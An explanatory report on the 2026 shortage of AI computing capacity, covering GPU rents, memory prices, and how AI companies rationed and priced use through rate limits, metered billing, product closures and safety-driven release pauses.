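Nebius announced that it would charge 17% to 21% more for selected GPUs from 1 October 2026, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The increase applied to pay-as-you-go customers, while those who reserved large clusters for several months could still get discounts. *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, a Chinese-language report by 赵, cites a price list that circulated on X. On that list, the hourly price of an H100 rose from $3.85 to $4.50, and that of a B200, a Blackwell chip, from $7.15 to $8.50.

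Nebius had already raised prices in May, by an average of 29% for ordinary hourly rentals and 51% for interruptible ones, which are normally cheaper because the provider can take the chips back when it needs them. According to an investor whom 赵 quotes, Nebius also tried auctioning scarce Blackwell capacity, and customers paid 15% to 20% more than its previous top price. If so, some buyers would have paid more than even the raised list prices.

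By mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals from specialist cloud companies, 4.6% more than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour. The two figures come from different samples, so they can't be compared exactly. But the first gives more weight to large rentals, which would lower it if big customers get discounts.

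| When | What the figure measures | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Peak rate, Belt and Thomas | about $8 |
| Early 2024 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $2.50–3.10 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 |
| Late 2025 | Rental rate, Belt and Thomas | $1.96 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | Rental rate, Belt and Thomas | $2.64 |
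| October 2026 | Nebius' pay-as-you-go price, 赵 | $4.50 |
| October 2026 | Completed rentals, EconoTimes | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price, EconoTimes | $3.53 |

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report from 5 December, gives two estimates for the B200. The index company Ornn put it at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before, and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. Both found a steep rise, but Ornn's was about 40% and SemiAnalysis's about 20%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a third figure, $9.52 on 28 November, and reports that the H100's price also rose that week.

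The shortage showed signs of easing in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was handing chips back and that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. New American restrictions on Chinese customers' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres had also freed capacity. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt would come back to the market, which he thought was a lot but not enough to cause a glut.

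The people who run the indexes were not yet convinced. Ornn had seen a single small dip in hourly rentals when the restrictions arrived, and Silicon Data had seen no effect on demand, according to Сизов. SpaceX's reduced price was still higher than all three estimates for the B200. These reports may be early evidence of a real change, since large private deals can weaken before an index shows it. But published prices up to the first days of December show that chips had become more expensive over the autumn.

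### Who got the chips

Companies that could commit early to very large amounts of computing capacity benefited most. By March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. AI developers had taken most of the large new clusters and renewed their contracts for older H100s, so those chips never came back on the market. Belt and Thomas estimate that customers commit to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. They name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that need vast amounts of capacity, and describe developers reserving it well before they know how much they will use.

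These buyers could pay a high price and also credibly promise to keep paying for five years. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a giant cloud company with a top credit rating signs the contract, then passes the computing power on to an AI developer. The owner of the chips can then borrow on good terms, because the lender is relying on the cloud company to pay. A start-up with eighteen months of cash cannot offer that assurance, even if it would pay more per hour.

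Small buyers had trouble finding chips to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, a tiny order by big developers' standards, half the providers it asked had completely sold out. Some large providers had stopped renting out single machines, which hold eight GPUs each. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters.

For a small firm that did find 64 H100s, the price increase was a serious expense. Running them for a year takes about 561,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $953,000 at the October 2025 price and $1.32 million at the March 2026 price. With a quarter due in advance, the firm would have needed about $330,000 before it could start work. The increase may have equaled one or two salaries at the firm, an amount OpenAI would hardly notice.

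Small tenants of data centres could face harsh conditions as well. 赵 relays a lending executive's account of a customer that rented a small part of a large data centre. The contract made the customer liable for the whole building's rent for a time if it paid late. The owner admitted that this was outrageous and said he could get away with it. One anecdote can't show how common such terms are, but it suggests that a shortage can hurt the weaker party through contract terms as well as higher prices.

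There is much less evidence about universities, and SemiAnalysis gives no separate figures for them. A research group that wants a few dozen GPUs for a few months would be looking in the same part of the market as a start-up, so it would probably find the same providers sold out. A grant budget fixed in October 2025 would have bought 28% fewer GPU hours at the March price. Groups with access to a university's own computers would have avoided the rise in rents, but they may still have had to wait for time on those machines.

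Customers caused some of the scarcity by reserving chips they did not use. Belt and Thomas cite an estimate that some clusters that businesses own or rent are used as little as 5% of the time, although they expect the leading AI developers to use theirs much more. Brokers told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some start-ups had rented too much. Reserving too much is sensible for each company, since running short could mean losing customers or delaying the next model, but it leaves others unable to rent the idle chips. More construction would help them, and so would a working resale market, which Belt and Thomas say the industry mostly lacks.

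This is a version of Altman's second result, except that "rich people" here means companies with large budgets and good credit. AI itself did not necessarily go to rich users. GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Rents rose, so tokens must have become cheaper. An AI company can pay more for a chip and still charge less per token if its models and software get much more out of each chip, or if it accepts a smaller profit. It can also limit how much each customer uses. The chip shortage was therefore much harder on companies that wanted to run or train their own models than on people who typed questions into someone else's.

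### Memory for data centres, and for phones

AI servers need large amounts of memory as well as GPUs. DRAM, often just called RAM, holds the data a processor is working on, and every phone and laptop needs it too. SemiAnalysis estimated that, in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for the kinds of DRAM used in phones and computers were heading for about four to five times their level a year earlier.

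Manufacturers could not quickly make more memory. According to StationLM's *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge*, a summary of a podcast, the main limit in 2026 is the supply of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where companies make chips. Without more of that space, manufacturers can increase output mainly by moving existing production lines to more advanced processes. The summary forecasts that the boom will last until mid-2027, well beyond the usual 15 to 18 months, though a podcast summary is weak evidence for a date. As with GPUs, when output can't grow quickly, a large new buyer mostly takes supply from other buyers.

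The giant cloud companies have been competing for memory and buying it before they need it, which has run down the major suppliers' stocks, according to StationLM. Its summary also links the surge in prices to delayed launches of consumer electronics.

Higher memory prices affect cheap phones more than expensive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a $150 phone contains $20 of memory and an $800 phone contains $40. If the price of memory triples and the makers pass on the whole increase, the cheap phone's price rises by $40, or 27%, and the expensive phone's by $80, or 10%. The maker of the cheap phone has little profit to absorb the increase, and it can't remove much memory without making the phone too slow to be useful.

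If phone makers raise prices or drop their cheapest models in response, someone with $150 to spend will have to borrow, buy second-hand, or keep an old phone for another year.

### Altman on memory in home computers

In October 2026 Altman discussed this shortage in an interview with the YouTube channel Cheeky Pint. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, he was explaining why he thought local inference was a bad idea. Local inference means running an AI model on one's own computer, usually an open-weight model that anyone may download.

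Altman said that "from a global allocation perspective" it is "quite terrible" for everybody to keep some of the world's limited DRAM at home and use it 5% of the time (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*). He argued that when supply is so short, people should want "maximum utilization in the cloud", and he was surprised that many people's intuition is the opposite.

The arithmetic behind this is sound. Memory that is busy 5% of the time is in use for a little over an hour a day. A data centre that can share the same memory among many users and keep it busy 60% of the time gets twelve times as much work out of it. Somebody who asks an AI a few questions each evening makes poor use of a computer with enough memory to run a large model.

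But the argument applies only to memory that people buy to run AI. A laptop needs some RAM of its own to open a browser or edit a photograph, however long it sits unused each day, so moving that RAM to a data centre would not make the laptop more efficient. Altman was talking about local inference, so he may well have meant only the extra memory needed for AI, though he referred to "everybody" and did not say where the 5% came from.

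Data centres do not always use their equipment well either. The low figure Belt and Thomas cite for some business clusters is, by coincidence, also 5%. If AI developers do much better, as they expect, the comparison still favours Altman, but how much depends on who is renting the cloud and how well they planned.

Running a model on a home computer also has advantages that don't depend on how heavily the machine is used. There is no monthly bill or rate limit, and no company can withdraw the model or raise its price. These advantages matter most in the kind of shortage Altman warned about in March. He also has a commercial interest here, because people who run free models at home have less reason to buy tokens from OpenAI.

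The replies were mostly jokes. Holwerda announced that he was installing an old type of operating system, which can use only about 4 GB of RAM, on a laptop with 64 GB, "just because I can". Tom's Hardware teased Altman for finding fault with the 32 GB in a reader's desktop when he has data centres full of memory. Musk replied, "The people deserve to have their RAM too!", and Moore (2026), in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'*, thought that for once he was right. Musk is an unlikely advocate for home users, since SpaceX is also building enormous AI data centres that need memory. None of these replies addresses the point about utilisation, but they do express a reasonable worry that a company competing for scarce memory is now telling everyone else that they are wasting theirs.

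Altman's remark is also hard to reconcile with what he said in March, when he objected to society deciding which uses should get scarce computing power. A "global allocation perspective" is the view of a planner, who ranks uses by how much good they do with a limited supply. He did not propose any rule for this, and the market can move memory into data centres without one, because AI companies can outbid the makers of cheap phones. But in that case, high prices send a scarce good to the richest buyers, which is the outcome he had said he wanted to prevent.

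While memory output can grow only slowly, building AI capacity probably shifts part of the shortage onto poorer buyers of other goods. A gigabyte in a data centre may serve hundreds of people and earn money all day, so its owner can pay far more for it than someone buying a first smartphone. The higher bid reflects how much the AI company can earn and is little guide to how badly the other person needs a phone. Some of the same people may gain from cheaper or free AI, but others may be unable to afford a device to use it on, since a phone is the only computer many people on low incomes have.

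How long the shortage lasts depends on the memory makers. Once they open new factories, data centres and phones will not have to compete so directly for memory. But if AI companies increase their orders just as fast, the memory makers will supply them first. To flood the market with AI without hurting phone buyers, memory production would have to grow faster than data centres' demand for it. In his March argument, Altman addressed only the supply of computing power.

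## How AI companies limited and priced use when capacity was short

Most people never rent a GPU, so a chip shortage affects them, if at all, through the terms of a subscription. In the spring of 2026, several AI companies changed those terms. They cut how much use the monthly fee bought, charged businesses by the token or turned new subscribers away, but seldom raised the fee itself. OpenAI also closed a well-known product.

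### What a flat fee hides

Many AI subscriptions charge a flat monthly price regardless of use. Belt and Thomas explain that when capacity ran short, sellers of these plans kept the price the same and restricted use through rate limits (caps on how much a customer may use in a given period), queues, or slower service.

Lowering a usage limit works like a price rise for anyone who reaches it. Someone who pays $20 a month and makes 400 requests pays 5 cents for each. If the company cuts the limit to 250, each request costs 8 cents, a 60% increase, even though the subscription price hasn't changed. The cut doesn't affect a subscriber who makes 50 requests a month. Within one plan, the limit resembles the equal ration in Weitzman's model, because it doesn't depend on a subscriber's income. Income matters again once the company sells a bigger plan with a higher limit.

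Companies can also save computing power by having a model do less work on each answer, which is harder for customers to detect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints* (2026) describes a dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, wrote that the tool had become worse between January and February, and users on X accused Anthropic of secretly lowering the model's reasoning effort. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called the accusation false. He said that Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users complained about how many tokens Claude used, and that it had announced the change and let people opt out. His reply addresses the charge of secrecy but doesn't settle whether the answers got worse.

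Buyers of the most expensive Claude plans have sued Anthropic, accusing it of misleading them about how much use the plans included, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Anthropic has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the case, arguing that the subscribers ignore the wording of its promises.

Flat fees work for the seller as long as most customers use far less than they paid for. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that agents ended this pattern, because scripts and automated tools can use far more AI than any person could by typing. Sellers of coding tools changed their terms first because those tools run agents for hours at a time.

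### The changes of March and April 2026

Windsurf, Cognition's coding tool, gives programmers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Subscribers used to spend credits, and a quick question used as many credits as a long job. *Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans* (2026) describes how Cognition replaced the credits on 19 March with an allowance that refills daily and weekly. Windsurf's *Quota-Based Usage* explains that how much of the allowance a request uses depends on the model and the number of tokens. Cognition estimated that, with the most capable models, the $20 plan would cover 7 to 27 messages a day and a new $200 plan would cover 42 to 170, or about six times as many messages for ten times the price.

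Belt and Thomas call these "hard weekly limits", which is too strong. Paying subscribers who run out can buy more at API prices, the per-token rates that developers pay to connect their own software to a model. They can also keep using some weaker models at no extra charge. Cognition said the old credits had made people afraid to ask quick questions and led them to cram several requests into one. It didn't blame a shortage. Its explanation is believable, since charging the same for small and large jobs encourages people to send large ones.

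OpenAI changed how it charged businesses for its coding tool, Codex, on 2 April, according to the announcement reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI brings usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans* (2026). Businesses could now buy Codex-only seats, each covering one worker. These seats had no fixed cost and no rate limits. OpenAI billed them by the token, so a firm couldn't know in advance exactly what it would pay. Standard ChatGPT Business seats still had limits on Codex, but their annual-plan price fell from $25 to $20 a month.

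OpenAI has since extended token-based pricing beyond coding. For large customers whose contracts allow it, the *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* lists rates in dollars per million tokens for ordinary chat as well as Codex.

Anthropic made the largest change for businesses. It introduced metered pricing in November 2025, according to a spokesperson, and the single $20 seat in February 2026. Many customers noticed only in April, as their old contracts ran out. The change is wrongly dated in many accounts, including those of Belt and Thomas, who put it in April, and Forrester, which puts it in May. Gizmodo also called it new in April, then printed a correction after the spokesperson gave the November date.

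According to Forrester, the old plans charged a flat $40 or $200 per worker each month and included an allowance of use. Under the new plan, the seat fee "doesn't include any usage", and the customer pays the standard API rate for every token, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* With a $20 seat fee, a worker who used to have a $200 seat now costs the firm less if they use under $180 of tokens a month. A worker who uses $580 of tokens costs $600, three times as much as before. A consultant who negotiates software contracts told The Information that costs could triple for some firms. Customers also had to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use, according to *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026).

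Belt and Thomas write that Anthropic explicitly tied the change to the shortage of compute. The spokesperson gave Gizmodo a different reason, that a shared pool of usage suits companies because light users waste nothing and heavy users "don't hit walls". Both reasons may be true, but neither is needed to explain the change. Tokens cost money to produce even when chips are plentiful, so a seller has enough reason to charge by usage if its heaviest customers cost more than they pay.

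Some workers still run into limits, but their own employers set them, and managers decide which uses of AI are worth the money. Firms that sign up online buy credits in advance, and when the shared balance runs out, no one can continue until someone with authority buys more. Managers can also cap what each person spends. Anthropic shows them how many workers are currently blocked and how many days of use the organisation has lost to its caps that month.

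Per-token pricing can also hide a price increase. Enterprise DNA (2026) points out that Anthropic kept its list price for Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But the model came with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. The same document could therefore cost up to 35% more to process.

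On 20 April, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, stopped accepting new subscribers to the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its AI coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). The free plan stayed open, and existing customers could still upgrade. GitHub said that agents had "fundamentally changed Copilot’s compute demands" and that without action the service would get worse for everyone. It also said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the monthly fee.

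Existing Copilot customers faced two limits. A session limit was meant to prevent overload at busy times, and customers who reached it had to wait. A weekly limit on tokens was meant to restrain agents that ran for long periods or in parallel. Customers who reached it could often continue, but only if they let Copilot choose the model. GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan and kept the newest for Pro+, whose limits were more than five times as high. It offered refunds to customers who wanted to leave.

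GitHub's post is the best direct evidence that a shortage of capacity, as well as its cost, drove the changes. GitHub turned away people who were ready to pay, whereas a company worried only about losses could have raised its prices and kept accepting new customers. In June, GitHub announced in *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) that it would accept new subscribers again over the following weeks and would prompt people who neared their limits to upgrade.

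Other companies had similar trouble with heavy users. On Google's developer forum in March, the paying subscriber DEV101010 (2026) complained that the allowance for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had run out halfway through a session. The reply from Google's side introduced credits that subscribers could spend to continue. Parekh recalls that in April Anthropic barred heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. The same month, Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from its $20 Pro plan, which would have meant that people who wanted the tool needed a $100 plan. Enterprise DNA reports that a post about the test drew nearly 900,000 views within hours. Anthropic soon reversed the change and said it had affected about 2% of new users.

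### The best price for the biggest customers

Large AI customers often pay less per token than small ones because they promise to spend millions of dollars a year. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about these discounts once a customer had used all the tokens it had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. Managers at three software firms described the practice, according to Parekh. Once a customer reaches its contract limit, the discount ends, and the customer must negotiate a new agreement or pay more.

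By November, Anthropic was cutting its rates by more than 30% for some of its biggest buyers and sometimes adding credits of up to $2,000 per user, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026). The article adds that the steepest discounts required customers to prove that a set share of their AI budget went to Anthropic. A start-up that buys a few thousand dollars of tokens has nothing comparable to offer. The discounts also suggest that Anthropic was less short of capacity by then, since a company that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to offer them discounts to use more.

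### The $20 subscriber

James O'Malley, the writer who wanted tokens for Christmas, pays $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and uses it to look things up, build software and help with his work. In September 2026 he kept reaching his usage limit, and ChatGPT would then refuse his requests for several hours, or even days. OpenAI offered him a $100 plan with five times the use, but he felt he couldn't really afford it, because he would have to choose between the extra tokens and things like Netflix and Amazon Prime.

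OpenAI charges five times as much for five times the use, with no bulk discount or penalty. Anthropic's individual plans follow the same pattern, according to Runbear (2026), with $100 buying five times the use of the $20 plan and $200 buying ten times the $20 plan's weekly use. The size of the step hurts O'Malley, because someone who needs 50% more use has to pay for five times as much or wait. Plus subscribers may have been able to buy a smaller top-up for some features, because OpenAI refers on its rate card to separate credit rates for them.

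O'Malley bases an argument about social justice on this experience. He writes that AI has turned thinking into something people can buy on demand, much as cloud computing let companies rent computers by the hour instead of buying them. People will then tackle problems with their own brains plus whatever computing power they can afford. He imagines agents that manage people's money and negotiate with the government over their benefits, and thinks living without one may become as hard as living without a smartphone. People with more money would get more done, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

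He attaches two conditions: AI must turn out to be as useful as its most optimistic backers expect, and computing power must stay scarce and expensive. Altman's remedy would help with the second. If the cost of producing a token fell by four-fifths, OpenAI could sell for $20 what it now sells for $100, and O'Malley could afford both his tokens and Netflix, though people who could pay more would still get more.

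His own case is also weaker than the one he worries about. A man who hits a limit while writing software on a $20 plan has already had a lot of use from AI. An agent that checks whether a family is receiving the right benefits might need only a small part of his monthly allowance. People who can't afford the $20 plan, or whose free allowance runs out halfway through such a task, have the strongest claim. A guaranteed minimum would help them more than a price cut on the $100 plan.

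### Sora, and planning inside companies

A company short of chips can drop a product as well as limit customers. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. The app had gone viral the previous autumn and, as AP (2026) noted, had raised alarm in Hollywood.

OpenAI closed its Sora video app partly to free computing capacity. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) linked the decision to growing demand for compute. In a later statement, quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), OpenAI said a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" would let it deliver more efficiently to "enterprises and developers". In April, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" over projects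 it couldn't pursue for lack of compute. Tunguz (2026) quotes her remark from the Wall Street Journal in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to shut down Sora. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, writes that Sora seemed to use a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it lagged behind its rivals. OpenAI was winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney and trying to reduce its losses. But these reasons are hard to separate from the shortage, because when chips are scarce, an unprofitable app uses chips that could be doing profitable work.

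Sora used a modest share of OpenAI's computing capacity. Tech Newsday puts its running costs at about $1 million a day. If all of that had been spent on renting H100s at the one-year rate of March 2026, it would have paid for about 18,000. That is far more than the 64 a start-up was looking for, but OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 were enough for several hundred thousand.

When Sora closed, compute moved from an app for the general public towards business customers, although no price rose. Altman had predicted that high prices would produce this result, but OpenAI's managers produced it by deciding where compute should go. He had objected to society making such choices, yet his own company has to make them whenever its chips run short. GitHub also made such a choice when it put existing subscribers ahead of new ones.

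Altman's three outcomes overlap in practice, since a company that sets a rate limit turns customers away under a rule it wrote and often offers to sell them more. The cases can be sorted by what a customer who wanted more could do.

| Date | Step | Could a customer pay for more? | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2025 | Anthropic meters new business plans | Yes, by the token | Price |
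| 19 March 2026 | Cognition sets daily and weekly quotas on Windsurf | Yes, by the token or with a bigger plan | Company's allocation, with price as a way out |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces Sora's closure | No | Company's allocation |
| 2 April 2026 | OpenAI sells Codex seats without rate limits | Yes, by the token | Price |
| 20 April 2026 | GitHub pauses new paid plans | No, until June | Refusal |
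| 20 April 2026 | GitHub tightens limits and moves Opus to Pro+ | Yes, with a bigger plan | Company's allocation, with price as a way out |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT locks O'Malley out | Yes, with a $100 plan | Company's allocation, with price as a way out |

AI companies limited individuals' use mainly by deciding how much each plan included, which models came with it and which products to keep. Individuals who could afford to pay more could get past those limits. For large businesses, price was the main limit, because they paid for what they used instead of receiving a fixed allowance. Outright refusal was less common, and GitHub's lasted about two months.

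Even metered pricing differed from the climbing price that Altman described, because these companies' rates didn't change from hour to hour. Belt and Thomas expect surge pricing next, with tokens costing more on a busy morning than overnight. That would be much closer to Altman's second outcome. It would also help anyone who can wait until the evening, which might include quite a few people who have time but little money.

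It is harder to say whether the companies planned badly. They knew things an outside official would not, such as which requests overloaded their machines, and their customers could complain or leave. Anthropic's quick retreat over Claude Code suggests that this pressure can work, though it works less well when every seller is short of chips and the alternatives also have limits. Subscribers also have no vote on whether coding should come before video, while citizens would have at least an indirect vote under a public scheme.

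### Models withheld for safety

Companies also hold models back because they are dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly forty organisations for reasons of "both capacity & security", according to Tunguz. The security concern was that a model very good at finding software flaws can help criminals as well as the people who fix them. Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them.

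Capacity may well have contributed, because April was one of the worst months of the chip shortage. Tunguz, an investor, expects sellers in a shortage to reserve their best models for their most profitable or strategic customers, which would look much like a security programme from the outside. But a company that lacked only chips could have set a very high price and sold the model to anyone who would pay. Choosing customers by who they are makes more sense if the seller fears what some buyers would do. Security therefore better explains the choice of partners, though capacity may help explain why there were so few.

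Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that stop people from misusing them. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development.

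In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Customers keep the models they already have. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Some of them had worked on inference, so the move may slightly slow Anthropic's efforts to get more answers out of each chip.

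A shortage is a much less likely explanation for the November pause than for the limits on Mythos Preview. Anthropic was offering its biggest customers discounts to buy more tokens that month, and had reportedly begun returning rented chips. Anthropic says it lacks adequate filters, so more data centres would not end the pause.

Safety limits can still leave the best AI with large organisations. Organisations that run important software are the natural partners for a programme like Glasswing, and a small firm can't simply pay for access. The public benefits if the partners repair software that everyone uses. But if such restrictions last, a few organisations could have much better models than everyone else for months, however cheap the older models become.

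Amodei also proposes that governments require testing by public agencies or organisations they license, and block models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards have improved to match. Officials would then decide whether a company may sell a model, but the company could still set its price and usage limits.

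## OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts and the falling cost of AI

AI can get cheaper during a chip shortage. Rents for AI chips were rising in 2026, but on 30 July OpenAI cut the prices of two of its newest models, one of them by 80%. The day before, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) had described a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". In March, Altman had expected such a shortage to lead to very high prices.

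### What OpenAI cut, and what it left alone

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Luna is the cheapest and fastest, Terra is in the middle, and Sol is the most capable. In June, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI prices on his blog, recorded launch prices of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Luna, $2.50 and $15 for Terra, and $5 and $30 for Sol. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the new prices in a company post on 31 July. Luna's prices had fallen by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. Sol's did not change.

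Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens, about as much text as a short book, and writes 10,000.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | $1.00 and $6.00 | 11 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 and $1.20 | 2.2 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, at launch | $2.50 and $15.00 | 27.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $2.00 and $12.00 | 22 cents |
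| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | $5.00 and $30.00 | 55 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | $8.00 and $40.00 | 80 cents |

OpenAI's best model at the start of December is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced, and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). But the task still costs more on OpenAI's best model than it did in July.

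By contrast, OpenAI's cheapest model has become cheaper. OpenAI charges $0.05 and $0.25 for GPT-6 Luna, Luna's successor, on a slower service priced at half the standard rate. At the standard rate, the task costs about 1 cent. OpenAI's best model cost five times as much as its cheapest for this task before the July cut, 25 times as much after it, and about 80 times as much by December. Token prices have fallen a great deal for people whose work a small model can do, but little or not at all for people who need the best model.

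After the July cut, subscribers' fees and allowances stayed the same, but work done with Luna or Terra used less of the allowance, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

Friar credited better engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. It had also helped OpenAI generate tokens over 15% more efficiently. If the two gains are separate, they lower the cost of an answer by about 30%. That would cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. Without other savings, either Luna launched at a price at least three and a half times its running cost, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss.

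The engineers also say that spreading requests better across machines "dramatically reduced" costs, though they give no figure. Competition probably also explains part of the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks. Cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the money.

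A company short of chips may also want its customers to use smaller models. OpenAI suggests that programmers use Sol to plan a change and Luna to write and test the code. Each job that moves from Sol to Luna probably frees some chip time. This would be a sensible reason for the price cut, though OpenAI did not give it as one.

OpenAI also charges by urgency. On its current price list, eligible background requests get 30% off if they can wait up to two hours and 40% off if they can wait eight. Its fastest service costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times that rate from March 2027. Like the surge pricing that Belt and Thomas expect, this pricing favours people who can wait.

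### How efficiency substitutes for building

If an answer takes 20% less chip time, the same chips can give 25% more answers. Across all 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025, that saving would have added as much capacity as almost half a gigawatt of new data centres. The real gain would be smaller, because OpenAI uses some of that compute to train models, but it would arrive much sooner than new data centres. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a collection of data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

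Using a smaller model saves chip time. In distillation, a large model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and engineers train a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

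Better serving software lets the same chips and model produce more output. A large model normally generates one token per full pass. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, that pass yields several tokens.

An agent sends the same instructions and history back to the model at every step. Caching stores the results of processing them the first time, so the work does not have to be repeated. OpenAI passes on much of the saving, charging $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8 for input that GPT-6.2 Astra has recently processed. If all the input in the 80-cent task were cached, the task would cost 42 cents.

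Friar writes that changes to the software that manages an agent's memory and tools raised Sol's score on a public set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the model.

AI chips have also become better value, with a dollar buying about 49% more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's data. The gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

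Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much each source of savings contributes. They worked out what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year. For open-weight models alone the factor was 4.6. Many companies can sell the same open-weight model, which leaves little room for a markup, so the team put the difference down to competition. Using an outside estimate that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, they split the total roughly as follows:

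5.3 ≈ 1.4 (cheaper chips) × 3.2 (better models and software) × 1.2 (competition)

Gains of this size can outweigh the rise in GPU rents. If a company pays 38% more for each chip but gets three times as much work out of it, its cost per answer falls by more than half.

### Altman's thousandfold claim

Altman said the cost of solving a hard problem fell 1,000-fold from o1 to GPT-5.4 in the 16 months before the summit, then added that the gap might have been "a little bit longer", according to Rev's transcript. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, 18 months before the talk. A 1,000-fold fall over 18 months works out at 100-fold a year.

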